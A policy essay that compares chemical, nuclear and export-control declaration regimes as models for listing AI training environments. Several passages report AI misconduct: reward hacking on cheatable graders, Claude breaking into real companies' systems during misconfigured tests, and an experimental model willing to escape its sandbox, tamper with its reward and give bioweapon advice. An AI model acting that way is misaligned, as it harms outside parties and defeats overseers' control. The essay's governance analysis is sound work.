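# Declaration regimes for chemicals, nuclear material and software as precedents for listing AI training environments

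## Training environments and the case for declaring them

A declaration regime is a set of rules requiring states or companies to report certain things they hold, make or sell, so that others can check the reports. Governments built the best-known ones in the twentieth century for nuclear material and toxic chemicals, and a looser arrangement among exporting countries covers weapons and some kinds of software. These regimes predate reinforcement-learning (RL) environments, which are software in which an AI model attempts tasks with a given set of actions and receives scores that the developer uses to train it. A government that wanted to permit AI tools but forbid autonomous AI agents would need to find out which of the two a company had been training, and the company's environments are a natural place to look.

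### Inside an environment

Barber and Denain, who studied the trade in training environments for the research institute Epoch AI, give as one example a working clone of Excel that comes with a raw dataset. The model is told to build a pivot table (a summary that groups and totals the rows of a larger table) showing revenue by region. That instruction and the grader that marks the attempt together make up one task. In this example the grader compares the finished table with a reference solution, while in other environments the grader is a second model that marks the work against a written rubric.

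In each round of training, the developer gives the model the instruction and lets it click and type until it stops, then resets the workbook and lets it try again, perhaps 64 times in all. Suppose two attempts produce the correct table and 62 fail, some because the model added up the wrong column and some because it never found the right menu. The grader gives the two successes a score of 1 and the rest 0, so the average is about 0.03. In the simplest version of the method, the training algorithm compares each attempt with that average, which puts the successes 0.97 above it and the failures 0.03 below. Before the next round, the algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine what it does) to make the actions in the successful attempts much more likely and the actions in the failed ones slightly less likely.

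If all 64 attempts fail, or all succeed, no attempt differs from the average and the model learns nothing. So several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One described discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

The interviewees' biggest worry was reward hacking, where the model finds a way to get a high score without doing the work. A grader that checked only the spreadsheet's totals would also reward a model that typed the numbers in by hand and never made a pivot table. This complicates regulating environments, because what the model learns depends on details of the grader that a label like "spreadsheet environment" doesn't reveal.

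*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo et al., 2026), a survey of RL environments, formally separates the environment from the task. It defines the environment as E = ⟨S, A, P⟩. In the spreadsheet case, S is every state the workbook could be in, A is the set of clicks and keystrokes available to the model, and P gives the probability that a particular action in one state leads to another. The task is T = ⟨R, ρ₀, γ, H⟩, where R is the reward, ρ₀ is the distribution of starting workbooks, γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less, and H is a horizon that fixes when the attempt ends. One environment can support any number of tasks.

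Barber and Denain found that people in the trade use "environment" and "task" loosely, that a clone of an application may hold hundreds of tasks, and that a coding environment often holds just one. The distinction matters a lot for a rule about autonomy, because agentic training means training a model to act over many steps with tools, and the number of steps is part of H, which belongs to the task. The same spreadsheet clone could be used to train a model to add one column or to keep a firm's books for a week. A regulator who listed only the clones would learn very little about autonomy.

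### Training, testing and data from one package

The spreadsheet package is not tied to reinforcement learning (RL). If the developer runs a finished model through the tasks without updating its weights, the package is a benchmark. If the developer saves the successful attempts and trains another model to imitate them, the package is a source of data for supervised fine-tuning, which needs only one good worked example per task, whereas RL needs many attempts of varying quality. One employee of an environment start-up told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. The amount of supervised use is harder to estimate, but a founder said that labs behind the frontier lean towards it because large RL systems are difficult to run.

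Commercial uses of environments overlap. Halluminate, a San Francisco start-up, tests models on financial work to find where they fail, then builds training environments aimed at those failures, according to the Fortune report *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026). Bespoke Labs raised $40 million in July 2026 to build environments that both train and test agents, according to *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026). *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes labs keeping logs from old training runs and using them to train later models during mid-training, a stage between a model's first bulk training on text and its final tuning.

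Possessing an environment is weak evidence of what its owner did with it, and the seller often doesn't know either. When Barber and Denain asked one founder how much customers used the company's environments for RL and how much for worked examples, the founder thought the question would be pretty hard to answer. A duty to declare would have to fall on the developer who runs the training, because nobody else reliably knows how the environment was used.

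### Prices and vendors

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups, newer AI labs and frontier labs, half by call and half in writing. None of the prices below comes from a published contract, but several interviewees agreed on the main ones. A task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, though complex software engineering tasks can, rarely, cost $20,000. Kourabi and Patel put a replica of a website at about $20,000, while one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. Two founders independently said that a lab pays roughly four to five times the ordinary price for exclusive use of an environment.

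On those numbers, a $20,000 spreadsheet clone and 200 tasks would together cost between $60,000 and $420,000. Mechanize, one of the vendors, estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing power per task during training, which would come to $480,000 for the 200 tasks. The clone and its tasks may well cost less than the computing power used to train on them.

The largest figure in circulation comes from The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. It is also the least reliable figure, because it is a second-hand report of a discussion. At the prices above, $1 billion would buy between half a million and five million tasks. Even so, it is small compared with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI's research computing was projected to cost in 2026.

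Newer figures suggest growth, though most come from vendors. Jerry Wu, chief executive of the nine-person company Halluminate, told Shao that it had passed the mid-eight figures in annualized revenue and had four of the top five closed-source US labs as paying customers. Wu thinks his environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to stay useful. Scale AI, an older data supplier, wrote in February 2026 that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved RL environments. Deeptune raised $43 million in March and four months later agreed to a takeover by Mercor, a much larger data company.

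In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies that specialize in training environments, almost all of them with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Larger data firms such as Surge, Mercor and Turing also sell environments. The labs build their own too, and one founder recently saw substantially more of this, partly because building in-house keeps a lab's training priorities secret. A regulator who relied on sales records would miss all of this in-house work. However, Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic requires its vendors to use specific technical frameworks in most domains, and a common format would make environments much easier to describe and compare.

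The trade in training environments crosses borders easily. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* estimates that American companies are selling roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese AI labs, and it identifies at least nine firms that do so. The total includes environments, but the article doesn't give their share. Once a vendor has built and sold an environment, selling it again costs almost nothing. Environments also lose value as models improve, so vendors have a strong incentive to sell them widely and soon.

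### Why somebody would want a list

A law might permit AI systems that answer a request and hand the result back to a person, but forbid systems that pursue a goal over many steps on their own. The finished product would be poor evidence of which kind a system is, because the same weights can run behind a button that inserts one spreadsheet formula or behind a program that lets the model operate the whole workbook for an afternoon. A company can replace the first with the second by changing the surrounding software, but it can't change the training so easily. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of cloned websites to train and develop ChatGPT Agent. A company that had made purchases like that and used them in training would struggle to argue that it had only been building a formula assistant.

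Training also comes before release, so a regulator who knew about the environments could ask questions before the public had the model. Training leaves ordinary commercial records too, such as contracts, invoices and files.

A second reason for declaring environments concerns their subject matter more than autonomy. ChinaTalk points out that coding environments also help a model find and exploit security holes, and that biology environments could help with weapon design. According to ChinaTalk, the line between acceptable and dangerous environments is hazy, and almost everything is currently allowed. Coding and biology environments are dual-use, the arms-control term for things that serve both civilian and dangerous purposes.

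The published arguments closest to a proposal for listing training environments are about restricting sales. Dagher (2026) argues in the Lawfare article *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that US policymakers can use existing law to stop American firms from selling AI training data to Chinese labs. Requiring developers to declare their own environments to an inspecting body is a different idea, and there seems to be no prominent proposal for it. The case for such a requirement is inferred from how training works, and there is a strong competing argument.

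### Checking compute or behaviour instead

Most people who write about verifying AI rules would rather count chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons. Compute, the processing power that goes into a model, is detectable because large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, excludable because governments can restrict who gets advanced chips, and quantifiable because engineers can count arithmetic operations. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) also describes algorithms and data as harder to track than chips. The spreadsheet clone does badly on all three criteria. It is a set of files with no heat signature, its vendor can copy it for free, and people in the industry don't agree on where one environment stops and the next begins.

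Governments have mostly based their oversight of AI on computing power. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report large training runs, until the next administration revoked it in January 2025. In November 2026, Washington said it would require data centers to get a US licence before renting computing power above a certain threshold to Chinese clients, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026).

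However, a compute count measures the size of a training run, not its content. The same chips could be training a model on pivot tables or algebra. Ansari describes software that distinguishes AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy when the data center cooperates, but this is a much coarser distinction than the one between agentic training and other AI training. The agentic share can also be small. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Google used under 5% as much compute on the final tuning of Gemini 2.5 Pro as on its initial bulk training, though other labs use more and the share has been growing. More generally, Ansari concedes that adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in its original training, and that a developer can stay under the threshold by training a small model on the outputs of a big one. Ansari concludes that regulators will eventually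 have to supplement compute-based rules with tests of what models can do.

Another alternative to listing training environments is to give the model a long task and see whether it finishes. Halluminate did something like this in August 2026, when it gave seven frontier models 88 tasks from a simulated company acquisition, one of which involved a 160-file data room and 21 emails. The best model averaged 51%. Such a test works however the model acquired its skill, which is a serious argument against a list of environments. A lab could use no environments and instead train on thousands of worked examples from somebody else's stronger model, a practice known as distillation. Its declaration would truthfully list no environments, but its model could still be an agent.

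Tests also have gaps. They come after training, they measure the model only with the tools the tester supplied, and the developer can resume training the next day. A behavioural test is probably still the best single check for a rule that separates tools from agents, but a list of environments would add earlier warning and some evidence of intent, which a test score can't provide.

### Three existing regimes

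The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and had 193 member states in 2024, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they have. The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules by the risk they pose, and members declare activities that involve them. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check compliance through routine visits and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits that one member requests on another's territory. Each member also sets up a national authority to deal with the OPCW and enforce the rules at home.

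The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is older, dating from 1957, and had 178 member states in 2024. Its checks, called safeguards, rest mainly on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. All but ten of the world's states have bound themselves by treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. These states declare the amount and location of all nuclear material on their territory, so the controlled item is a physical substance, wherever it is. IAEA inspectors visit the declared facilities to measure the material, check the plant's layout and service cameras. The agency can't punish anyone, but its inspectors' findings go to a board of 35 states, which can refer a case to the UN Security Council.

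The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996 as the successor to a stricter Cold War body, is a voluntary understanding among exporting countries. To join, a state must produce or export relevant goods, belong to other non-proliferation agreements and run effective export controls. Members meet in Vienna every year and agree by consensus on two lists, one of munitions and one of dual-use goods and technologies, including software. They also tell each other about transfers and some of the export licences they have refused. Each government decides how to apply the lists through its own law, and no outside body checks whether it applies them.

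### Earlier comparisons with AI

Wasil and colleagues compared all three regimes with AI governance, along with the US–Russian nuclear arms treaties and the Biological Weapons Convention. Their first lesson is that an agreement needs verification. Their best evidence is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has none. The Soviet Union belonged to it and ran a secret weapons programme of more than 50,000 people until defectors exposed it. They also caution that consensus can produce gridlock, as Russia has shown by obstructing updates to the Wassenaar lists, and that close inspection can expose trade and state secrets. Both the OPCW and the IAEA, they add, depend on the Security Council or individual states for serious enforcement. For AI, they suggest on-site inspections and access to code and data centers, and leave the development of verification methods to future work. They don't discuss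 exactly what an AI agreement would list, the question that matters most for environments.

Baker looked only at nuclear verification and reached what he calls qualified optimism. He argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI treaty would shrink to ones that states have already managed in the nuclear case. The preparation is considerable, and involves developing chip inspection methods that protect private data at an acceptable price and setting up an early, incomplete system with room to grow. His argument covers only the verification of training that needs very large numbers of specialised chips, not whether a treaty would be wise or whether negotiations would succeed. He adds that the public wouldn't know about a nuclear programme that stayed secret, so inspections may have a worse record than it appears. His optimism was not meant for software,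 and it would be a mistake to extend it to training environments.

Ansari sorted 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to working and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least ready. Ansari acknowledges that the ratings are one author's reading of the published literature, and they leave out who would support or oppose each mechanism. Ansari also lists four ways in which the comparison with the IAEA fails. Border officials can detect nuclear material because it is radioactive, but they can't detect chips that way. The IAEA works only by consent. It took decades to build, and AI is moving faster than that. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them without the physical obstacles that surround uranium, although Ansari notes that the weights of frontier models run to terabytes and somebody might notice them leaving. A training environment such as a spreadsheet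 clone is probably far smaller, and its vendor routinely sends copies to customers.

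## How the three regimes decide what goes on the list

A declaration regime attaches its duties to controlled items, which the rules name or describe so that holders know to report them. The wording matters because people who want to avoid the duty will read it as carefully as people who want to comply. None of the three regimes relies on a plain list of names.

### Three schedules of chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules list toxic chemicals and their precursors, the ingredients that react to form them. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* sets out what members should consider when they decide which schedule a chemical belongs in.

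| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to the Convention | High | Significant | Some |
| Toxicity and other properties | "Would" enable use as a weapon | "Could" enable it | "Might" enable it |
| History as a weapon | Counts towards listing | Not a criterion | Counts towards listing |
| Role as a precursor | Goes into the final stage of making a Schedule 1 poison | Takes part in a final-stage reaction, or is otherwise important, for Schedule 1 chemicals or Schedule 2 poisons | Important for making Schedule 1 chemicals or Schedule 2 precursors |
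| Civilian use | Little or none | Not made in large commercial quantities | May be made in large commercial quantities |
| Example | Sarin | Thiodiglycol, an ink solvent and mustard gas ingredient | Phosgene |

Whether a chemical goes on Schedule 1 or Schedule 3 depends mostly on its civilian use. Sarin is on Schedule 1 and phosgene is on Schedule 3. Both have been used as weapons, and phosgene has killed far more people, but the chemical industry needs large amounts of it to make plastics. The guidelines don't weight the criteria, so members still have to use their judgement. Chlorine, which the German army released at Ypres in 1915, is on no schedule. Waterworks all over the world use it, and inspectors probably couldn't handle reports from all of them.

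Many entries cover a family of chemicals. The entry that includes sarin describes the part of the molecule that its members share and gives a range of alkyl groups (small chains of carbon and hydrogen) that can attach to it. Under a rule in the annex, when an entry describes chemicals with two alkyl groups and lists the possible groups in brackets, every combination counts as listed unless the annex explicitly exempts it. If two positions on the same atom can each hold any of four groups, one line covers ten combinations, four with matching groups and six with mixed ones.

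The chemical schedules list some poisons as families, so a chemist can't escape them by swapping one listed group for another. This approach works because molecules with similar structures often have similar effects on the body, and close structural resemblance to a listed poison is one of the criteria for Schedule 1. Family listing doesn't cover poisons with a different core structure. Members added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 only in 2019, decades after Soviet chemists developed them.

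### The purpose test behind the schedules

According to the annex, the schedules only identify the chemicals to which the treaty's checks apply, and don't define chemical weapons. The definition, in Article II, is much wider. In the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992), the Geneva text that became the treaty, a toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, regardless of its origin or how it is made. Under a rule known as the general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical or precursor is a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the "types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

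The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine, protection against toxic chemicals, military uses that don't depend on toxicity, and law enforcement. The same tank of phosgene can therefore count as a raw material at a plastics plant and a weapon at an army depot.

The condition about types and quantities matters because inspectors can't observe intentions. A laboratory that keeps a few grams of sarin to test gas masks has a plausible protective purpose. If it kept ten tonnes, an inspector could rule out that purpose from the quantity alone.

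The draft doesn't explain why it uses both a list and a purpose test, but either one alone would have clear problems. If the schedules were the whole definition, a state could invent a nerve agent outside the listed families, or fill shells with chlorine, and neither would count as a chemical weapon. If there were only a purpose test, a plant manager wouldn't know which of the site's many harmful chemicals to report, and inspectors would have little idea which factories to visit first. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the draft's preamble cites, gave the negotiators an example of this. It has a similar purpose test but no list of germs and no inspectors.

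Some of the draft's definitions combine a list with a purpose test. Equipment counts as a chemical weapons production facility if it makes Schedule 1 chemicals, or any other chemical that could serve as a weapon and has almost no permitted use. The draft defines riot control agents, such as tear gas, in general terms, as unscheduled chemicals with irritating or disabling effects that wear off soon after exposure. Each member then has to declare the name, structural formula and registry number of every one it holds. Writing a general description and leaving members to name the specific items is a sensible approach for anything that comes in many versions.

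### Activities and equipment on the nuclear lists

IAEA safeguards originally centred on nuclear material, which is a poor guide to whether a state is hiding a programme. Mayhew (2022), in *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, describes how the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme pushed the agency to ask states for more. In 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to a state's safeguards agreement. Its two annexes list things other than nuclear material.

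Annex I lists 15 activities, and a state must describe the scale of each at every location where it takes place. They include making rotor tubes for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, making nuclear-grade graphite and building hot cells, the shielded rooms where workers handle intensely radioactive material. A state may have to declare a factory that has no uranium on site, because the factory's products are a sign that somebody is, or soon could be, making nuclear material.

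Richard Hooper, then a director at the IAEA, told the committee negotiating the protocol that the entries were chosen to cover every known process for obtaining nuclear material by identifying indicators of each. Some indicators prove that such a process exists, while others only suggest it. Hooper put beryllium metal in the weaker group because a state could get the same effects without it. Boron-10 matters more for safeguards, but it is dual-use and need not imply anything sinister. The existence of tritium, by contrast, shows that there is nuclear material somewhere. None of the three is among the 15 activities, and Mayhew treats tritium as a gap worth closing. The annex also omits accelerator-driven systems, another of his case studies.

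Annex II lists equipment and non-nuclear materials whose exports a state must report, and whose imports it must confirm if the agency asks. The negotiators based it on an existing list from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, to avoid negotiating a new one. Many entries contain the phrase "especially designed or prepared", which comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The entry for reactor pressure vessels, for example, covers metal vessels especially designed or prepared to contain the core of a reactor.

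The phrase spares the makers of ordinary tanks and boilers from reporting, and Mayhew explains that it was meant to confine entries to items with only a nuclear use. As a result, the entry misses general-purpose components that happen to be good enough for a reactor. That gap is tolerable in Annex II because, as Mayhew stresses, the annexes aren't export controls. They give the IAEA a fuller picture of a country's nuclear work, which can be useful even if it is incomplete.

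### Measurements and "specially designed" in the Wassenaar lists

Many entries on the Wassenaar Arrangement's dual-use list use measurable thresholds so that an export official can decide whether a particular product needs a licence. The entry on encryption, for instance, covers products that use a symmetric algorithm (where the same key locks and unlocks a message) with a key longer than 56 bits. The official can check the key length on a data sheet, but a manufacturer can design a product to stay just within the threshold.

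Components and software often have no convenient numerical threshold, so the lists rely on the phrase "specially designed". An entry might cover software specially designed to develop or produce a listed machine. Such an entry covers a custom control program that has no other use, but not general-purpose software that does the job equally well. The 2013 entry on intrusion software relies on the same phrase.

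The Wassenaar lists don't define "specially designed", so each government interprets the term itself. US export regulations define it in unusual detail. An item is controlled if its development gave it the properties that are peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance, but the regulations exempt screws and other fasteners. They also exempt certain parts and software that the maker developed for uncontrolled products too, if documents from the time of development, such as an engineer's emails, show this.

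### Listing an environment by name or file hash

Nobody appears to have drafted a list entry for an RL environment, so any wording is hypothetical. If a regulator wanted developers to declare environments that could train autonomous agents, a good entry would still cover the spreadsheet clone with its pivot-table task after a trivial edit, such as renaming the "Revenue" column "Sales". It should also allow harmless research, such as a graduate student using the clone to find out why models make arithmetic mistakes.

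The simplest entry would be the environment's name or its file hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes completely if a single character changes. Renaming the column would take the clone off the list in a second, and the edited version would train a model just as well. The entry would catch only people who aren't trying to avoid it, such as the student, who downloaded the original and has no reason to edit it.

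Names work better in chemistry because a variant molecule is a different substance, and someone has to make it and test whether it still works. Listing whole families doesn't make file hashes work either. A chemical entry covers a handful of alkyl groups, whereas a workbook can be edited in endless ways, and an entry for "all spreadsheet clones, whatever their columns" would describe the software's properties rather than list hashes.

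Hashes would still be useful after a developer had made a declaration. As with riot control agents, the regulator could describe what must be declared and the developer could supply the identifiers, in this case hashes. An inspector who later found a file on a training server could check its hash against the declared ones.

### Listing by tools, steps and network access

A Wassenaar-style technical entry might cover any environment that lets a model operate a computer, allows more than 100 steps per attempt and has a network connection. Renaming a column wouldn't change any of these features, but some other edits would.

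The easiest way around a threshold of 100 steps is to cap attempts at 99. The developer could then divide a week of bookkeeping into 20 tasks, each starting from the workbook as the previous one left it. But the training algorithm would no longer reward an early action for a result that appears several tasks later, and learning to plan ahead may depend on such rewards. A workaround that interferes less with training is to give the model a tool that runs a script of 50 clicks and count each script as one step, so that 99 steps cover 4,950 clicks. An entry would need a careful definition of a step, and engineers would keep finding ways around it.

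A developer can be wrong about something as basic as whether its systems have network access, as Anthropic discovered in 2026. In four cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside partner, the instructions told Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that it had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, and Claude broke into real companies' systems. A declaration written in good faith before the tests would have described those environments as offline.

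Developers can use logs to correct a mistake like this, though it takes some work. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that included one of the four incidents. The company then scanned about 481 million, including transcripts from RL environments, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. That search found no further case of similar severity. An inspector checking a technical entry would probably need records of what happened during training as well as the environment's specification.

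The technical entry tends to cover harmless research too. The student's model may well need 200 clicks to fix a large workbook, and many simulated robots and game-playing programs take more steps. Hooper's distinction between proof and suggestion helps explain why the entry covers this work. A long horizon is close to necessary for training a model to work alone for long periods, but far from sufficient. Graders and a way to reset the workbook are even weaker signs, since any benchmark has them.

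### Listing by purpose

A regulator could instead borrow the general purpose criterion. The rule would forbid developers to hold environments for training autonomous agents, and permit environments for any other purpose as long as their types and quantities fit that purpose. Developers could not evade this rule by renaming a column, capping the steps or writing a new environment that no official has seen. The student would not break the rule, because her purpose is permitted.

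It is hard to prove what a company intends to use an environment for. The type of task helps, because a company that claims to be building a formula assistant can easily explain 200 tasks that each ask for one formula, but not 5,000 tasks that each ask for a week of bookkeeping. Quantity is harder to interpret than in chemistry, because files are so easy to copy. The number of distinct tasks, or the amount of training on them, would be better evidence than the number of copies.

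The company could also claim that it holds the long tasks only for testing, and the inspector would have to check the training logs to test that claim. Asking whether the environment was "specially designed" for training wouldn't settle the matter either. That criterion would also miss a developer who trained a model on an ordinary copy of Excel with a short grading script, much as Annex II misses an ordinary metal vessel that ends up in a reactor.

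Some legitimate research would look alarming under any technical description. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a large model on 80 real RL environments that were open to reward hacking. In simulated tests, the resulting model was willing to break out of its sandbox (the sealed-off computer system in which it runs), tamper with its own reward function and give advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. The purpose was to understand how training goes wrong, which is close to what the Chemical Weapons Convention calls a protective purpose. The model was still dangerous to have on a server, so permission for this kind of work would need conditions.

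As in the Convention, a technical description could determine who has to report, and a purpose test could determine what is forbidden. A student whose work exceeded 100 steps would then have to fill in a form but could continue her project.

### A list of approved methods

All the entries above are things to watch for, and anything not listed is unrestricted. A positive list instead names what developers may use and forbids or restricts everything else.

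*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published example. It is a draft treaty from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. Under the draft, training runs below 10²² arithmetic operations need no approval. Runs above 10²⁴ are illegal, as are runs above 10²³ that continue the training of an existing model. For any other run, the developer must give an international technical body all the training code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing. The inspectors also check that the code uses only methods on an "AI Technique Whitelist".

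The draft lets the technical body decide what goes on the whitelist, subject to a US or Chinese veto. It defines methods broadly, including model architectures, data generation and RL algorithms, but its examples don't include environments. That is a serious gap if the aim is to separate tools from agents, because the same approved RL algorithm could train either, depending on the tasks. The technical body would have to approve environments, or at least maximum horizons, as well as algorithms.

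However, Scher and colleagues intended the whitelist to help enforce their proposed ban on research that makes AI training more efficient. An unfamiliar technique in a training run would be evidence that somebody had been doing such research in secret. The list seems to be a minor part of their scheme, since MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement doesn't mention it.

Most of the restriction would also come from the draft's limits on computing, before the whitelist applied. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations. The environment vendor Mechanize estimates $2,400 of computing per task, which is roughly 3.4 × 10²¹ operations if each chip rents for $2.50 an hour. By that rough arithmetic, training an existing model on three tasks would trigger inspections, and training it on 30 would be illegal. A run on the full package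 of 200 spreadsheet tasks would be illegal whatever the whitelist allowed.

A positive list handles trivial edits better than any other kind. If a regulator approved individual environments, renaming a column would produce a clone that wasn't on the list, and the developer would need a new approval to use it. But honest developers edit their environments constantly, and every bug fix would also need a new approval. Scher and colleagues partly anticipate this for training procedures by having the technical body approve a set of small modifications in advance. Research would suffer more, because researchers often want to try methods that aren't on any list. The draft protects such research only through its lower threshold and some exemptions for work such as safety evaluations and medical technology.

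The draft also avoids the need to establish intent. Any AI development that breaks the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an excessive quantity undermines a claim to a permitted purpose, but the type of chemical also matters. Scher and colleagues infer purpose from the quantity of computing alone, which makes enforcement simpler but would sometimes be unfair.

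### How AI companies sort their own environments

Anthropic has already run something like a positive list of environments. By spring 2026 it was producing RL environments faster than its reviewers could check them, and in April it froze all changes to the ones it used for its production models for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as broken tasks, misconfiguration and graders that a model could cheat. Anthropic says that environments needing fixes had to pass a new certification before returning to training, and that every environment now has to conform to an agreed specification.

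The freeze shows that a large developer can put its whole collection through a common review, which is encouraging for anyone who wants declarations. It also shows how a review can fail, because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags from automated monitors as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

Anthropic has found that environments which reward cheating, or which a model can't solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour. A technical entry listing an environment's tools, steps and network access would not reveal these faults. An environment whose grader accepts typed-in totals in place of a pivot table could be worse in this respect than a 500-step environment with a sound grader.

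Later in the summer, after the break-ins came to light, Anthropic paused what it called "higher-risk" RL environments for several weeks on models it hadn't yet released. Most RL training has since resumed, but some high-risk environments are still waiting for human review or better monitoring software. The body of the post doesn't define "higher-risk". Anthropic adapted a program that detects unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment, and installed it in the paused environments. That suggests it was mainly worried about environments from which a model might reach the outside world, but this is an inference. The post doesn't give enough detail for another company to classify its own environments the same way.

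OpenAI had also paused some work over safety concerns, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), and its sorting rule is clearer. OpenAI requires its strictest security for all cyber-related work and for any workload that involves its specialised cyber models or its Astra models, which may have a critical level of hacking ability. A regulator could copy the part about Astra fairly easily, since a developer knows which model it is training, but "cyber-related" would need a definition. Under this rule, the spreadsheet clone gets the strictest security when Astra trains on it and may get ordinary security when a smaller model does, although the files are identical.

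## How much must be made or held before it has to be declared

A developer can use a description such as "more than 100 steps per attempt" to determine whether it has the kind of environment a regulator wants to hear about, but the description applies to a student with five such tasks as well as a company with 50,000. The chemical and nuclear regimes deal with this problem by setting quantities for what they control. Some are declaration thresholds, above which a holder must report, and others determine how closely inspectors look.

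### Thresholds for chemicals

The verification annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets a declaration threshold for each kind of chemical and, in most cases, a higher threshold above which inspectors may visit.

| Chemical | What counts | Declare above | Inspect above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Amount a site makes in a year | 100 g for research or medicine; any amount for protective work | Every declared site |
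| Schedule 2, BZ | Amount a plant makes, processes or uses up in a year | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, rest of Part A | The same | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, Part B | The same | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Amount a plant makes in a year | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes across the site |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Amount a site makes in a year | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Amount a plant makes in a year | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

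BZ is a drug that causes delirium, and the US Army once made it into a weapon. The other chemicals in Part A are also poisons, while Part B consists of precursors such as thiodiglycol, a solvent used in ink. An ink maker that uses 900 kg of thiodiglycol a year doesn't have to declare it. If it uses 2 tonnes, it has to file a declaration, and if it uses 12 tonnes, it can also expect inspections. The count for Schedule 2 covers the previous three calendar years and the plans for the next one, so a company can't avoid declaring by stopping production shortly before the form is due.

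A member may also hold no more than 1 tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals together at any time, and may acquire no more than 1 tonne in a year. Most production has to take place at a single small facility where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres, so a government that decided to exceed the 1-tonne limits would have only small equipment to do it with.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a laboratory that makes less than 100 g of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine doesn't have to declare them. The exemption doesn't cover protective work, such as testing gas masks, although the treaty permits it. The Verification Annex gives no reason for this, but protective work probably looks more like a weapons programme than any other permitted purpose does.

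Mixtures need a separate rule because a trace of a scheduled chemical in a large tank of something harmless could otherwise trigger a declaration. The annex generally exempts mixtures with a low concentration of a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical, unless the chemical's total weight and ease of recovery would pose a risk to the treaty's purpose. The annex leaves the exact percentages to guidelines that the members approve later. A printer who buys ink containing a little thiodiglycol therefore has nothing to report, unless the amount of ink is very large and the solvent is easy to extract.

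None of these allowances apply to chemicals made for weapons. When it joins, a member must declare every site that has made a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical for chemical weapons since 1 January 1946, however little it made.

### Military use and the burden on industry

The annex doesn't derive its thresholds, but it's easy to see why some are higher than others. According to the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*, the requirements are stricter for chemicals that pose a greater risk. The threshold for phosgene is 30,000 times the threshold for BZ. An army would need tonnes of phosgene to fill its shells, and the plastics industry uses far more than that every year. If the Schedule 3 threshold were 1 kg, many harmless laboratories and workshops would have to file forms, and inspectors would learn very little from them.

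The thresholds in the last two rows of the table have a different basis, because the chemicals there are on no schedule and most are harmless. A US government rule, *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, explains that these declarations are meant to find facilities capable of making warfare agents or precursors. The threshold uses a plant's ordinary output as a measure of its capability. Phosphorus, sulfur and fluorine have a lower threshold because they are common ingredients of poisons (sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulfur), so a plant that routinely handles them already has some of the equipment and experience needed to make such poisons.

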